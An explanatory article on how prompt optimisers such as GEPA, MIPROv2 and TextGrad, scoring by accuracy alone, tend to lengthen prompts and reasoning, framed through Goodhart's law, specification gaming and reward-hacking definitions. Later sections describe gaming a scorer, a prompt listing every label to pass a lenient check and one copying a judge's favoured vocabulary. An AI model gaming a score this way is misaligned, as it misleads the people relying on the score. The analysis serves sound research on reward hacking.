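# How searching for prompts by accuracy alone lengthens instructions and reasoning

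## How a program searches for a better prompt

A prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model reads before each input. For example, a shop that uses a language model to sort customer mail might attach each new message to the prompt "Label the message refund, delivery or other". The model's accuracy can differ considerably between two prompts that mean the same thing to a person. For years people searched for good wordings by manual trial and error. A prompt optimiser is a program that automates this search. It proposes new versions of the prompt, scores each on example tasks with known answers, and keeps the best.

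Such a search normally uses two language models. The task model carries out the task with the prompt being tested, and the proposer reads the results and writes a revised prompt. One model can do both, but the proposer runs far less often, so users tend to pair a strong proposer with a cheap task model. The standard arrangement in *GEPA in depth*, a guide to one optimiser in DSPy, an open-source toolkit for building programs out of language-model calls, is GPT-4o as proposer and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as task model. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B for the task and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus write the revisions.

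The example tasks are divided into training, validation and test sets. The proposer may read everything in the training set, including the right answers. The optimiser chooses among candidate prompts by their scores on the validation set, whose questions the proposer is not shown. Researchers keep the test set out of the search and use it only to judge the chosen prompt. If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy uses the training set both to propose prompts and to choose among them, and logs a warning that the prompts will overfit, meaning that their gains may not carry over to new questions.

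### What the search maximises

The number that the optimiser tries to raise is the target metric, most often the share of correct answers. Write M(p, x) for the task model's answer to question x under prompt p, and let s compare that answer with the right answer y, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With n examples, the search looks for

p* = arg max over p of (1/n) · [ s(M(p, x₁), y₁) + … + s(M(p, xₙ), yₙ) ]

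or in words, the prompt with the highest average score. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, write the ordinary objective of prompt optimisation in this form for a single prompt. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, maximise the same average for programs that chain several prompts together.

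No term in the formula measures length. A prompt's score depends only on the fraction of answers that are correct. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct, the score is 0.80, whether the prompt has 30 words or 3,000 and whether the task model replies with a word or a page.

Some versions of the search have a budget, but it doesn't limit prompt length. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) caps the number of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example, together with its scoring. Each rollout uses one unit of the budget, whether the prompt has 30 words or 3,000.

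Scoring prompts by accuracy alone is a convention. The optimisers accept almost any scoring function, so a user could write one that penalises length, and some newer methods do so by design. When the user scores by accuracy alone, accuracy is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants.

### One round of GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) keeps a pool of candidate prompts. The pool starts with only the prompt the user wrote, which GEPA scores on every validation example before the first round.

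In each round, GEPA picks one candidate prompt from the pool and runs the task model with it on a small batch of training examples (three by default in DSPy). It records each run's input, any reasoning the task model wrote, the answer and the score. The scoring code can add a comment, such as a compiler's error message. The proposer receives all of this along with the current prompt and writes a new prompt. According to DSPy's guide, GEPA leaves out examples with a perfect score by default so that the proposer works from failures.

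The task model answers the same batch again with the new prompt. If the average score on the batch rises, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. GEPA repeats this process until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the best average validation score. In a system with several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time, in rotation, and can also merge two candidates that have improved different parts of the system.

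Validation scoring uses most of the rollout budget. Agrawal and colleagues' runs with the small model Qwen3 8B took about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per benchmark. People run these searches because they can raise scores. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, the average test score across six benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 65.2 per cent.

### A small prompt, revised twice

Take the shop's prompt from above, seven words long, and suppose that it labels 13 of 20 validation messages correctly. (The shop, its messages and its scores are invented.) GEPA draws three training messages. The task model gets two right, but it labels "The lamp came broken and I want my money back" as delivery, where the shop's staff had put refund. The proposer reads the failure and writes:

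"Label the message refund, delivery or other. If the customer wants money back, choose refund, even when the message also mentions a delivery."

Under this version the model gets all three right. The rewrite joins the pool and scores 15 out of 20 on validation.

In the next round GEPA happens to pick the new version and draws three other messages. This time the failure is "Can I swap these boots for a size 9?", which the task model calls a refund and the staff had called other. The proposer keeps what is there and adds:

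"A request to swap an item for another size is 'other'. First write one sentence on what the customer is asking for, then give the label."

The batch average rises again, and the validation score goes to 16 out of 20. The prompt has grown from 7 words to 23 and then to 49, and the task model now writes a sentence before each label instead of just one word. The longer prompt and the added sentence affected the score only through the labels.

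Suppose the proposer had instead returned a ten-word version of the first revision that got the same two of three messages right. The batch average would not have risen, so GEPA would have discarded it. Even a shorter rewrite must strictly improve accuracy to be accepted.

### What the Pareto front compares

A Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one objective without losing on another. In the prompt optimiser GEPA, each objective is the score on one validation task, so a search that uses 20 validation messages has 20 objectives. Neither prompt length nor cost is among them.

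Suppose one of the shop's validation messages reads "If it isn't here by Friday I want my money back. Where is it?", and the right label is delivery. The original prompt gets it right, but both revisions get it wrong because their rule about money back leads the model to choose refund. The original prompt stays on the front despite its lower average because it has the best score on that message. The first revision drops off if the second gets the same messages right plus one more. GEPA then picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from the remaining two, with better odds for the one that has the top score on more messages. The length of a prompt doesn't affect its odds, so they would be the same if the original were 700 words long.

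GEPA chooses the final prompt by its aggregate score, not by the front. According to DSPy's guide, "The frontier is for exploration; the aggregate is for selection." For this reason, Büssing and colleagues, whose own method does trade accuracy against cost, classify GEPA as single-objective.

Sampling from the front adds variety to the search. A search that always rewrites the current leader can use its whole budget on small changes to one idea. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Always rewriting the leader raised the average score by 6.05 points over the starting prompts, keeping a shortlist of the top four raised it by 5.11, and sampling from the per-task front raised it by 12.44. The size of the advantage may differ on other models, since they tested only one small model, but the result is a good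 reason to sample from the front, even though it has nothing to do with keeping prompts short.

### MIPROv2 and TextGrad

MIPROv2, the current version of the MIPRO optimiser introduced by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, first prepares worked examples and candidate instructions, then searches for the best combination. It runs the program on training questions and keeps transcripts of the correct runs as worked examples for the prompt. A proposer then writes candidate instructions using a summary of the data, a summary of the program, some of the worked examples and a randomly drawn tip. One tip that DSPy mentions is "be concise", so some candidates may be concise by chance, but they must still score best to be chosen. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 possible prompts, or 10,000 combinations for a program with two prompts, which is too many to test in full. MIPROv2 therefore fits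 a statistical model that predicts a combination's score from the scores so far, and tests the promising ones. Each trial uses a batch of validation questions, 35 by default. Every few trials, it runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set, and the user receives the one that scores highest in these full runs. Unlike GEPA, MIPROv2 does not rewrite instructions based on their failures.

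TextGrad is named after the gradient used to train neural networks, a list of numbers showing which way to adjust each parameter. The method, introduced in *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), replaces those numbers with written comments. The task model answers a question, and an evaluator compares the answer with the right one. A stronger model comments first on what was wrong with the answer, then on how the prompt should change. A final call uses the comments to revise the prompt. In the paper's prompt experiments, each batch held three questions and the search ran for 12 rounds, so it used 36 training examples, possibly with repeats. After each round the optimiser kept the revision only if accuracy on the validation set had gone up, so this method too would reject a revision that shortened the prompt without raising accuracy.

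### Reasoning before the answer, and what it costs

The starting prompts in the TextGrad experiments all asked the model to think step by step, which means writing out its reasoning before giving the answer. This is a well-known way to get better answers from a language model. It helps because a model writes one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. A model that has written 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 can use both results when it writes that 17 × 24 is 408. Many recent models reason like this before answering without being told to.

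A prompt can change the length of the answers as well as its own length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues began with the prompt "Think step by step", which gave an accuracy of 72.9 per cent on GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The optimised prompt, which raised accuracy to 81.1 per cent, instructed the model to restate the problem in its own words, break it into smaller steps, explain each calculation in detail, verify each step and re-check the calculations. Nearly all these instructions require the model to write more. A prompt with eight worked examples selected by an older DSPy optimiser also reached 81.1 per cent, but there the added text was in the prompt itself.

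The cost of text depends on whether the model reads it or writes it, because providers set separate prices for input and output tokens. The prompt counts as input on every call, while the reasoning and answer count as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the software developer Simon Willison gives $4 and $20 from December 2026. In all three cases, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The usual explanation is that a model can process input tokens together but must generate output tokens one at a time, each with a fresh pass through the network, which occupies the hardware for longer.

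The gap can be much wider for a prompt that stays the same from call to call. Providers can store the processed form of repeated input and charge less for reading it again: $1 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.20 for Claude Fable 5.2. At that last rate, 1,000 extra tokens of reasoning cost as much as 200,000 extra tokens of stored prompt. (Token counts from different models do not compare exactly. Anthropic notes that the tokenizer it has used since Opus 4.7, the component that cuts text into tokens, may produce up to 35 per cent more of them for the same text.)

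The shop's two revisions added about 50 tokens to the prompt and 20 to each answer. At ordinary Claude Fable 5.2 rates, the added instructions would cost about $400 per million messages, and the one sentence of reasoning would cost about $800.

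## What an accuracy score leaves out, and when that becomes gaming

The shop wants correct labels, but it also pays for every token that the task model reads or writes. Suppose a correct label is worth v dollars more to the shop than a wrong one. The shop then wants the prompt with the highest value of

U(p) = v · A(p) − C(p), where C(p) = w_in · t_in(p) + w_out · t_out(p)

A(p) is the share of new messages that the task model labels correctly under prompt p. The average call uses t_in input tokens and t_out output tokens, at prices w_in and w_out. C(p) is the cost measure that Büssing and colleagues built into their optimiser. They treat cost and accuracy as separate objectives so that users don't have to choose v before the search.

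U also leaves out the time a customer waits and the hours someone spends keeping a long prompt up to date. But it is enough to show what happens when a search maximises accuracy alone, which amounts to setting both token prices to zero.

### A worked example with two prompts

Büssing and colleagues averaged the prices of Claude Opus 4.6 across the vendors that offer it on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to several hundred models. The averages were $2.72 per million input tokens and $25.43 per million output tokens. The table shows the rounded costs of two invented prompts at those prices.

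| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per call | 300 | 1,500 |
| Output tokens per call | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Correct answers per 1,000 calls | 800 | 804 |
| Cost per 1,000 calls | $5.90 | $19.34 |

B gets four more answers right and costs about $13.44 more, or $3.36 for each extra correct answer, so it is the better prompt only if v is above $3.36. A shop that loses a $200 order whenever it misreads a complaint might pay that, but it would be a waste of money for a shop whose staff notice a wrong label and fix it in ten seconds. A search that scores by accuracy alone picks B for both shops, however much more it costs.

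About three quarters of the extra cost comes from B's longer answers. Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model, but B isn't better value at newer prices. At the $8 and $40 that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2, each extra correct answer would cost $6.40, assuming the same token counts and accuracies.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

An accuracy score is a proxy objective because it covers only part of what the user wants. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) represents true quality as a list of scores, such as correctness, novelty and cost, which the user weighs and combines into one number. Accuracy is only one score on such a list.

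The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it to control things. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four different failures that people were using the phrase to describe.

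In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. If fifty prompts are about equally good, the one with the top validation score probably scored highest partly because the validation questions happened to suit it. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this happens with every inexact measure.

The extremal variant arises when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In one of their examples, a formula omits terms that are small in the range people have observed, and selecting on the formula then leads to a range where those terms are large. Cost can behave like those omitted terms in a prompt search. Among short handwritten prompts with one-word answers, costs differ by fractions of a cent, and the more accurate prompt is nearly always the better value. That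 may not hold among prompts that run to thousands of words and call for a page of reasoning.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure without advancing the goal it stands for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to rate longer answers higher. Selecting for its ratings then yields longer answers that are no better. A score that only compares a label with an answer key doesn't have this flaw, but many prompt searches use a language model as the judge.

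The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A prompt search can go wrong without a second party, simply by keeping the prompts that score best.

How much harm comes from pushing a measure up depends on the kind of error in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a simple model in which the measure is the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law holds, and a higher measure still tends to go with a higher goal. When the errors are occasionally enormous, more so than the goal itself, pushing the measure up does harm, because among the very highest scores a higher measure goes with a lower goal. The result doesn't carry over directly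 to prompts, because accuracy stops at 100 per cent and cost isn't random noise. But it suggests looking at the most expensive candidates, such as a prompt that occasionally sets off a very long chain of reasoning, as well as at the average.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to sit over the blue one, but designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

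An accuracy score also omits conditions, but omission alone isn't gaming. When prompt B gets four more messages right, the shop gets what it asked for, though it may not like the price. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unwelcome tricks and welcome surprises lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart. They put the flipped block at one end and Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in 2016, at the other. Where a long prompt belongs depends on what the user intended, and many users have never said how much they would pay for a correct answer.

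### Reward hacking in the strict sense

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace the appeal to intentions with a comparison of two rankings. They work with policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. For prompts, a policy is the task model together with one prompt. Let J₁ be a policy's expected reward on the proxy and J₂ its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

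J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, for at least one pair of policies, switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With accuracy as the proxy and U as the true reward, prompts A and B are such a pair whenever v is below $3.36. Two equally accurate prompts are not such a pair, even if one costs twice as much, because switching between them doesn't raise the proxy.

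Leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise the proxy and lower the true total. But if the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted details must together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes.

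The same reasoning gives a condition for prompts, if we assume for now that validation accuracy equals true accuracy. With n validation questions, the smallest possible difference in accuracy is 1/n, which is worth v/n dollars per call. If v/n is larger than the cost difference between any two candidates, accuracy never ranks a worse prompt above a better one. It only fails to separate candidates that tie, which makes it what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification of the true reward. Prompts A and B differ by 1.34 cents per call, so with 250 validation questions a correct answer must be worth more than $3.36 to meet the condition. With 2,500 questions, it must be worth more than about $34. A larger validation set is usually an improvement, but it also lets the search select prompts for smaller gains in accuracy, regardless of their cost.

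They show that if the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or rates them all equally. For a finite set, such as the prompts that one search compares, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but accuracy may not be one of them. They call their definition arguably too strict because it counts any misranked pair, even one that no search would come across, and they stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking.

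Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Optimising a proxy fails the test if it lowers the true reward below that of a reference policy under which the two are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this condition as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward, π* is the best policy by the proxy and π_ref is the reference policy. For a prompt search, the natural reference is the user's original prompt. A search that raises accuracy from 53 to 65 per cent while tripling the token bill passes for any user who values correct answers even moderately. A search that starts from A and returns B fails for anyone with v below $3.36. This test is probably more useful for someone deciding whether to keep an optimised prompt, since the alternative is usually the old one.

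### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure, which none of these definitions describes, is how hard a search pushes for a higher score. In a prompt search, it grows with the number of candidates tried and the strictness of selection. Manheim and Garrabrant represent it as a threshold score that a candidate must reach, with a higher threshold meaning greater pressure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as e^(−α), where α is the weight of a term that keeps behaviour close to random. As α shrinks towards 0, the pressure approaches 1 and only the proxy counts.

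They used this scale to see how often extra optimisation pressure does harm. In small artificial worlds, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, they paired a true reward with proxies at various distances from it and increased the pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for prompts. Still, heavy optimisation of a flawed proxy often did not cause such a fall in these experiments, so it does not always do harm.

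Akhbari argues for tracking the total number of candidates scored in a search that runs over many rounds, however they are divided among the rounds. As that total grows, the winner is more likely to be a candidate that the score overrates. The search also has more chances to find a candidate that is slightly more accurate but has much longer instructions or reasoning.

### Why a cap on prompt length does not bound behaviour

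Limiting how far the prompt may grow does less to stop a search going too far than it seems to, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains why. The paper compares three ways of raising a language model's score. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. Selection draws several answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the best score. Prompt optimisation changes the text the model reads.

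To compare the three methods, Wahi measures how far each moves the model's behaviour from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, d. It is zero if the new system gives every answer with the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the new system favours answers that the old one rarely gave. Limiting d also limits how much the scorer's average error can change. If the errors all lie in a range of width M, the average can't change by more than M · √(d/2), whichever method is used.

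In training, a developer can penalise d directly. In selection, returning the best of n answers gives a d of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Limiting the length of prompts makes their number finite but gives no useful cap on d, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens.

The shop's prompt shows how much a few words can change behaviour. Suppose the task model explains itself in one answer out of 1,000 under the original wording, and in 990 out of 1,000 when told to write a sentence first. That change alone makes d at least 6.8. Moving behaviour that far by selection would require picking the best of at least about 2,400 answers. Yet a 500-word policy on gift vouchers would leave d near zero in a shop whose customers never mention vouchers. A cap on prompt length therefore limits t_in and the amount of text that someone has to maintain,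 but it doesn't limit t_out, because even a four-word instruction such as "Think step by step" can make answers longer.

A small d doesn't protect a system from a flawed score, as Wahi shows with three equally likely answers. All three are worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second full marks. One system moves far from the start (d = 0.280) towards the first answer, and the scorer overrates it less than before. Another barely moves (d = 0.013), but towards the second answer, and the scorer overrates it more. In an example with five answers, the scorer overrates the most common one, and true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04 even within a tightly restricted set of policies that stands in for prompts. Wahi declines to rank training, selection and prompting by risk, because the risk depends on whether a method can reach the behaviour that the scorer gets wrong.

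### The argument that accuracy-only search lengthens text

The case for expecting longer text than the user would choose rests on four premises.

1. The user cares about cost, brevity or upkeep.
2. The score does not depend on any of these.
3. The search can change them.
4. Changes that raise or preserve the score lengthen the text more often than they shorten it.

Some users do want only accuracy. A researcher who compares optimisers on a public benchmark may not care about the token bill, and in a hospital one wrong answer may cost more than a year of tokens. For them v is so large that C(p) hardly matters, so accuracy describes their aim fairly and the argument doesn't apply. But wanting accuracy at any price is a stronger preference than it sounds. If B's lead over A were 0.01 points instead of 0.4, each extra correct answer would cost about $134, and the search would still choose B.

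Others care about cost but can argue that repeated input is cheap. Anthropic normally charges 10 per cent of the standard input price for text it has already stored, 5 per cent on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5.1. If all the input in the worked example cost a tenth as much, the price of an extra correct answer would fall from $3.36 to $2.62, because most of B's extra cost comes from output. The objection is much stronger when the longer prompt doesn't lengthen the answers. If B's answers were as short as A's, an extra correct answer would cost 82 cents at full price and 8 cents at the stored price. The discount requires steady traffic, though. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes or twice the input price for an hour, so a shop that gets one message every two hours would never benefit. The discount also doesn't reduce the work of maintaining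 1,500 tokens of instructions.

Length can still affect an accuracy score. If a long prompt distracts the task model, the prompt's score will fall and the search will avoid it. A search can also have a token budget. Büssing and colleagues stopped every run after the task model had used 7.5 million tokens, enough for 15,000 calls with prompt A but only about 3,600 with prompt B. Long candidates therefore shorten the search, but the budget doesn't penalise them in any comparison, so B still beats A whenever the search compares the two. When a language model judges the answers, the score may even favour length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists needless wordiness among the features that training against such scores tends to exaggerate.

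Whether the search can change length depends on the set-up. An optimiser that only picks among ready-made instructions of similar size has little control over t_in, and a hard limit on answer length restricts t_out. When the search can change length, theory gives some reason to worry. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a user who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them, with limited resources. It derives conditions under which optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely makes the user's overall utility arbitrarily low. A prompt search can't do that much damage, since accuracy has a ceiling and models limit how much text they read and write. But it makes a similar trade when it uses more tokens to raise accuracy, the one attribute it is scored on.

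The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system that optimises only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this isn't obviously true, since extremes are likely if a high score requires unusual conditions, but less so if ordinary ones are enough. Similarly, if a 40-word prompt already sorts the shop's mail almost perfectly, scoring by accuracy alone doesn't push the search towards 4,000 words. Because the score ignores length, the prompt could get longer or shorter.

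The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that helpful changes usually add text, which logic alone can't establish. Deleting a useless sentence lowers the score no more than adding one does, and GEPA rejects both changes because it accepts a rewrite only if the score on a small batch rises. Some searches have ended with shorter prompts or shorter answers than they began with. The claim is statistical and depends on what proposers write and what task models respond to, so it may hold for one pairing of models and fail for another. This makes the evidence on how much prompts grow more important to the argument than any theorem about proxies.

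Even if all four premises hold, they imply only that text will tend to be longer than the user would choose. Whether the user ends up worse off than before the search depends on what the added text achieves.

### Three ways to end up with too much text

Sometimes the added text does nothing. In a shop without vouchers, the voucher policy changes no label and no score, but the shop pays for it on every call. Wang and colleagues describe the underlying weakness as compression, meaning that a simple score gives the same mark to many different behaviours and so gives the search no basis for choosing between them. This is waste, and "gaming" is too strong a word for it. Krakovna and colleagues' definition doesn't apply, because the mail still gets sorted. The prompts with and without the policy aren't a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition either, because their accuracy is equal.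 Laidlaw and colleagues' test would detect the waste only if it outweighed everything else the search had gained.

In other cases the text does improve accuracy, but it uses a resource that nobody counted. Prompt B's four extra correct answers, for example, are a real improvement that would carry over to new messages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits this case best. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, Prompt B reveals a hackable proxy for a user with v below $3.36 but not for a user with v above it, although the prompts, the answers and the bill are the same for both. It is specification gaming only if a reasonable price was part of the intended outcome, and a user who would have paid the bill would consider the price fair.

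The third possibility is that the score rises because of an error in the measure. Suppose the shop's scoring code marks an answer correct if the right label appears anywhere in it. A prompt that tells the model to list all three labels would then score 100 per cent without sorting any mail. This is specification gaming under any definition. It is also reward hacking, both in the strict sense and relative to the starting prompt, and it is causal Goodhart, because the score rises for a reason unrelated to sorting. Real cases can be less blatant. In one that Wahi cites, a prompt copied the vocabulary a judge favoured and so raised its pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without finding defects any more precisely. If task quality stays the same, the two prompts tie under the strict definition. If the true reward also counts tokens, any extra length the trick requires breaks the tie.

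Overfitting, a gain that does not carry over to new examples, is different from all of these. It can occur even when the scorer makes no mistakes and tokens are free. Write Â(p) for the score on the validation set and S(p) for the score that the same scoring code would give on an unlimited supply of new messages. The gap between what the search sees and what the user gets is then

v · Â(p) − U(p) = v · [Â(p) − S(p)] + v · [S(p) − A(p)] + C(p)

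Overfitting widens Â − S, the gap between the score on the sample and the expected score on new cases. Exploiting the scorer widens S − A, the gap between that expected score and the rate of correct answers. C includes both useless text and the extra text needed for higher accuracy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, and it matches the regressional variant. It falls outside Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares two rewards in the same environment and so leaves no room for sampling error.

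Each of these problems needs a different check. Fresh questions expose overfitting, but a prompt that tells the model to list every label will still score 100 per cent on them if the same code marks the answers. Reading the answers reveals that trick, but finding out what they cost requires counting tokens. A single added rule can cause more than one of these problems. If the staff mislabelled one message in a 20-message validation set and the proposer adds 25 tokens of instructions to match it, the score will rise by 5 points. The rule will do nothing for most new messages, make the model mislabel the few that resemble the original, and add about 7 cents to the cost of every 1,000 calls.

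## Why each revision tends to add rules

When a search scores only accuracy, whether a prompt grows or shrinks depends mainly on the proposer's revisions. A proposer can respond to a failure by adding, rewording or deleting text. Adding is usually the safest choice, and optimiser designers often ask for it.

### From a failure to a new rule

The shop's first revision included the rule "If the customer wants money back, choose refund, even when the message also mentions a delivery." Suppose a later batch of training messages includes "Where is my parcel? If it's lost I want my money back." The staff labelled this message "delivery", but the task model follows the rule and answers "refund".

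The proposer could delete the rule, but the rule probably fixed something, and the complaint about the broken lamp that led to it isn't in this batch. The proposer could also write a shorter, more general rule, such as "Choose the label for what the customer wants done now," but that might change the labels of messages it can't read. Or it could add "If the customer is asking where an order is, choose delivery, even when the message mentions money." This fixes the failure and, as far as the proposer can tell, changes nothing else. A person editing a colleague's instructions would probably add a sentence too.

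By default, GEPA makes deletion even harder by showing the proposer only the failures in each batch. The proposer doesn't see the messages that the existing rules helped the model get right, so it can't distinguish a rule that prevents errors from one that does nothing. To tell them apart, someone has to delete the rule and run the task model again. Testing each of 30 rules this way on 300 validation questions would take 9,000 runs, more than Agrawal and colleagues used in any of their full searches with Qwen3 8B.

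The template in GEPA's documentation, reproduced in Mintlify's *reflective evolution*, instructs the proposer to fix the problems "while maintaining what works well". Three failed examples provide little evidence of which sentences work well, so the cautious choice is to keep all of them. Biddulph and Carroll found that distracting and unhelpful instructions remained in the prompts GEPA produced, and they needed a separate step after the search to remove them.

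### What designers ask the proposer to do

Agrawal and colleagues print the instructions they gave GEPA's proposer. They told it to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the new prompt, because the task model may not have that information in future. They also told it to include any strategy the task model used that would work on other questions. They didn't ask it to shorten, merge or remove anything, but they didn't forbid it either.

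One prompt search started from a single line for a system that answers questions by searching twice, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It ended with about a page of instructions, including a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The instruction to look for whatever the first search had missed appeared in at least five places.

Agrawal and colleagues also trace the revisions that led to the best prompt for PUPA, a benchmark in which a system must get help from an outside model without revealing private details about the user. They say each revision added "targeted nuances". Much of this text was probably useful, since a task model can't follow a convention it hasn't been told about, and GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's PUPA test score from 78.6 to 94.5.

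Some designers explicitly tell the optimiser to keep old rules. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser in which several language-model agents write code to analyse the task model's errors, and a last agent, the generator, writes the revised prompt. The designers tell the generator to "Keep all existing rules from the parent prompt intact", and also to avoid bloat and unnecessary sentences. A generator that follows both instructions can add few rules and tighten the wording of old ones, but it can't drop a rule that has stopped being useful. It must link every addition to specific errors, but it doesn't have to show that the old rules are still needed.

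Zhu and colleagues compared SAGE with two simpler strategies that used the same proposer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let it restructure the prompt freely. SAGE's prompts were about four times as long as the others on one benchmark but the shortest on another. So an instruction to keep every rule doesn't by itself determine a prompt's length. Zhu and colleagues think SAGE needed to add less on the second benchmark because its error analysis located the required fix more precisely.

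Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, use a single agent, ReAPO, which runs the prompt on all the training examples, examines up to 15 of the worst answers and writes a revision. Under the heading "cumulative prompt building", they tell it that "each round should append or refine strategies for specific failure types" and that it should not rewrite a prompt that already performs well. They also tell it that on small test sets a difference of less than about five points may be noise, and that it may keep a neutral change that adds useful strategies. They do not say the same about a neutral change that shortens the prompt.

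These instructions are sensible because a complete rewrite can lose whatever made the old prompt work, and an agent that reverts after every small drop would spend much of its time reacting to chance. Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested a trimmed set of instructions without the cumulative rule. The full set did better on four of five benchmarks, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. But the trimmed set also lacked most of the guidance on analysing errors and had the agent examine five bad answers instead of 15, so the gain may have little to do with the cumulative rule.

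In one test of ReAPO, which involved looking up insurance claims and recommending appeals, an accumulated rule did harm. An early revision added an instruction to return the answer as plain text instead of through the submission tool, so the affected runs ended without an answer that could earn a score. Every later revision kept the instruction. ReAPO still improved the score from 57.3 to 80.2 per cent, but GEPA, which can go back to a different candidate in its pool, reached 90.3. Even an instruction that caused failures stayed in the prompt, and a rule that has no effect is much harder to notice.

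### Patches from a few errors at a time

*ESPO* (Liu, Tang et al., 2026) attributes much of the growth to how few errors the proposer sees in each round. According to the paper, GEPA reflects on three to eight randomly chosen errors at a time, so it writes rules for individual symptoms, and later rules repeat or contradict earlier ones. The paper's own optimiser groups all the training errors into patterns before it changes the prompt.

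One example comes from a benchmark on which the task model labels tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The model made 16 errors on the training tweets, which fell into five patterns. In four cases it labelled a factual sports report positive because of a word such as "wins", when the right answer was neutral. In another four it labelled a ranking, such as a list of the top five teams, neutral when the right answer was positive. A proposer that read only the sports errors might write a rule that words of achievement don't make a tweet positive. It would then have to add an exception when a ranking came up in a later round. If it read both groups of errors together, it could write one rule that separates them.

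GEPA's prompt for this benchmark had the kind of overlap they describe. It told the model to watch for negation words and also noted that "not bad" is positive. It warned about sarcasm and, further on, about rhetorical questions. Liu and colleagues' prompt covered both in one sentence, which told the model to go by the intended meaning.

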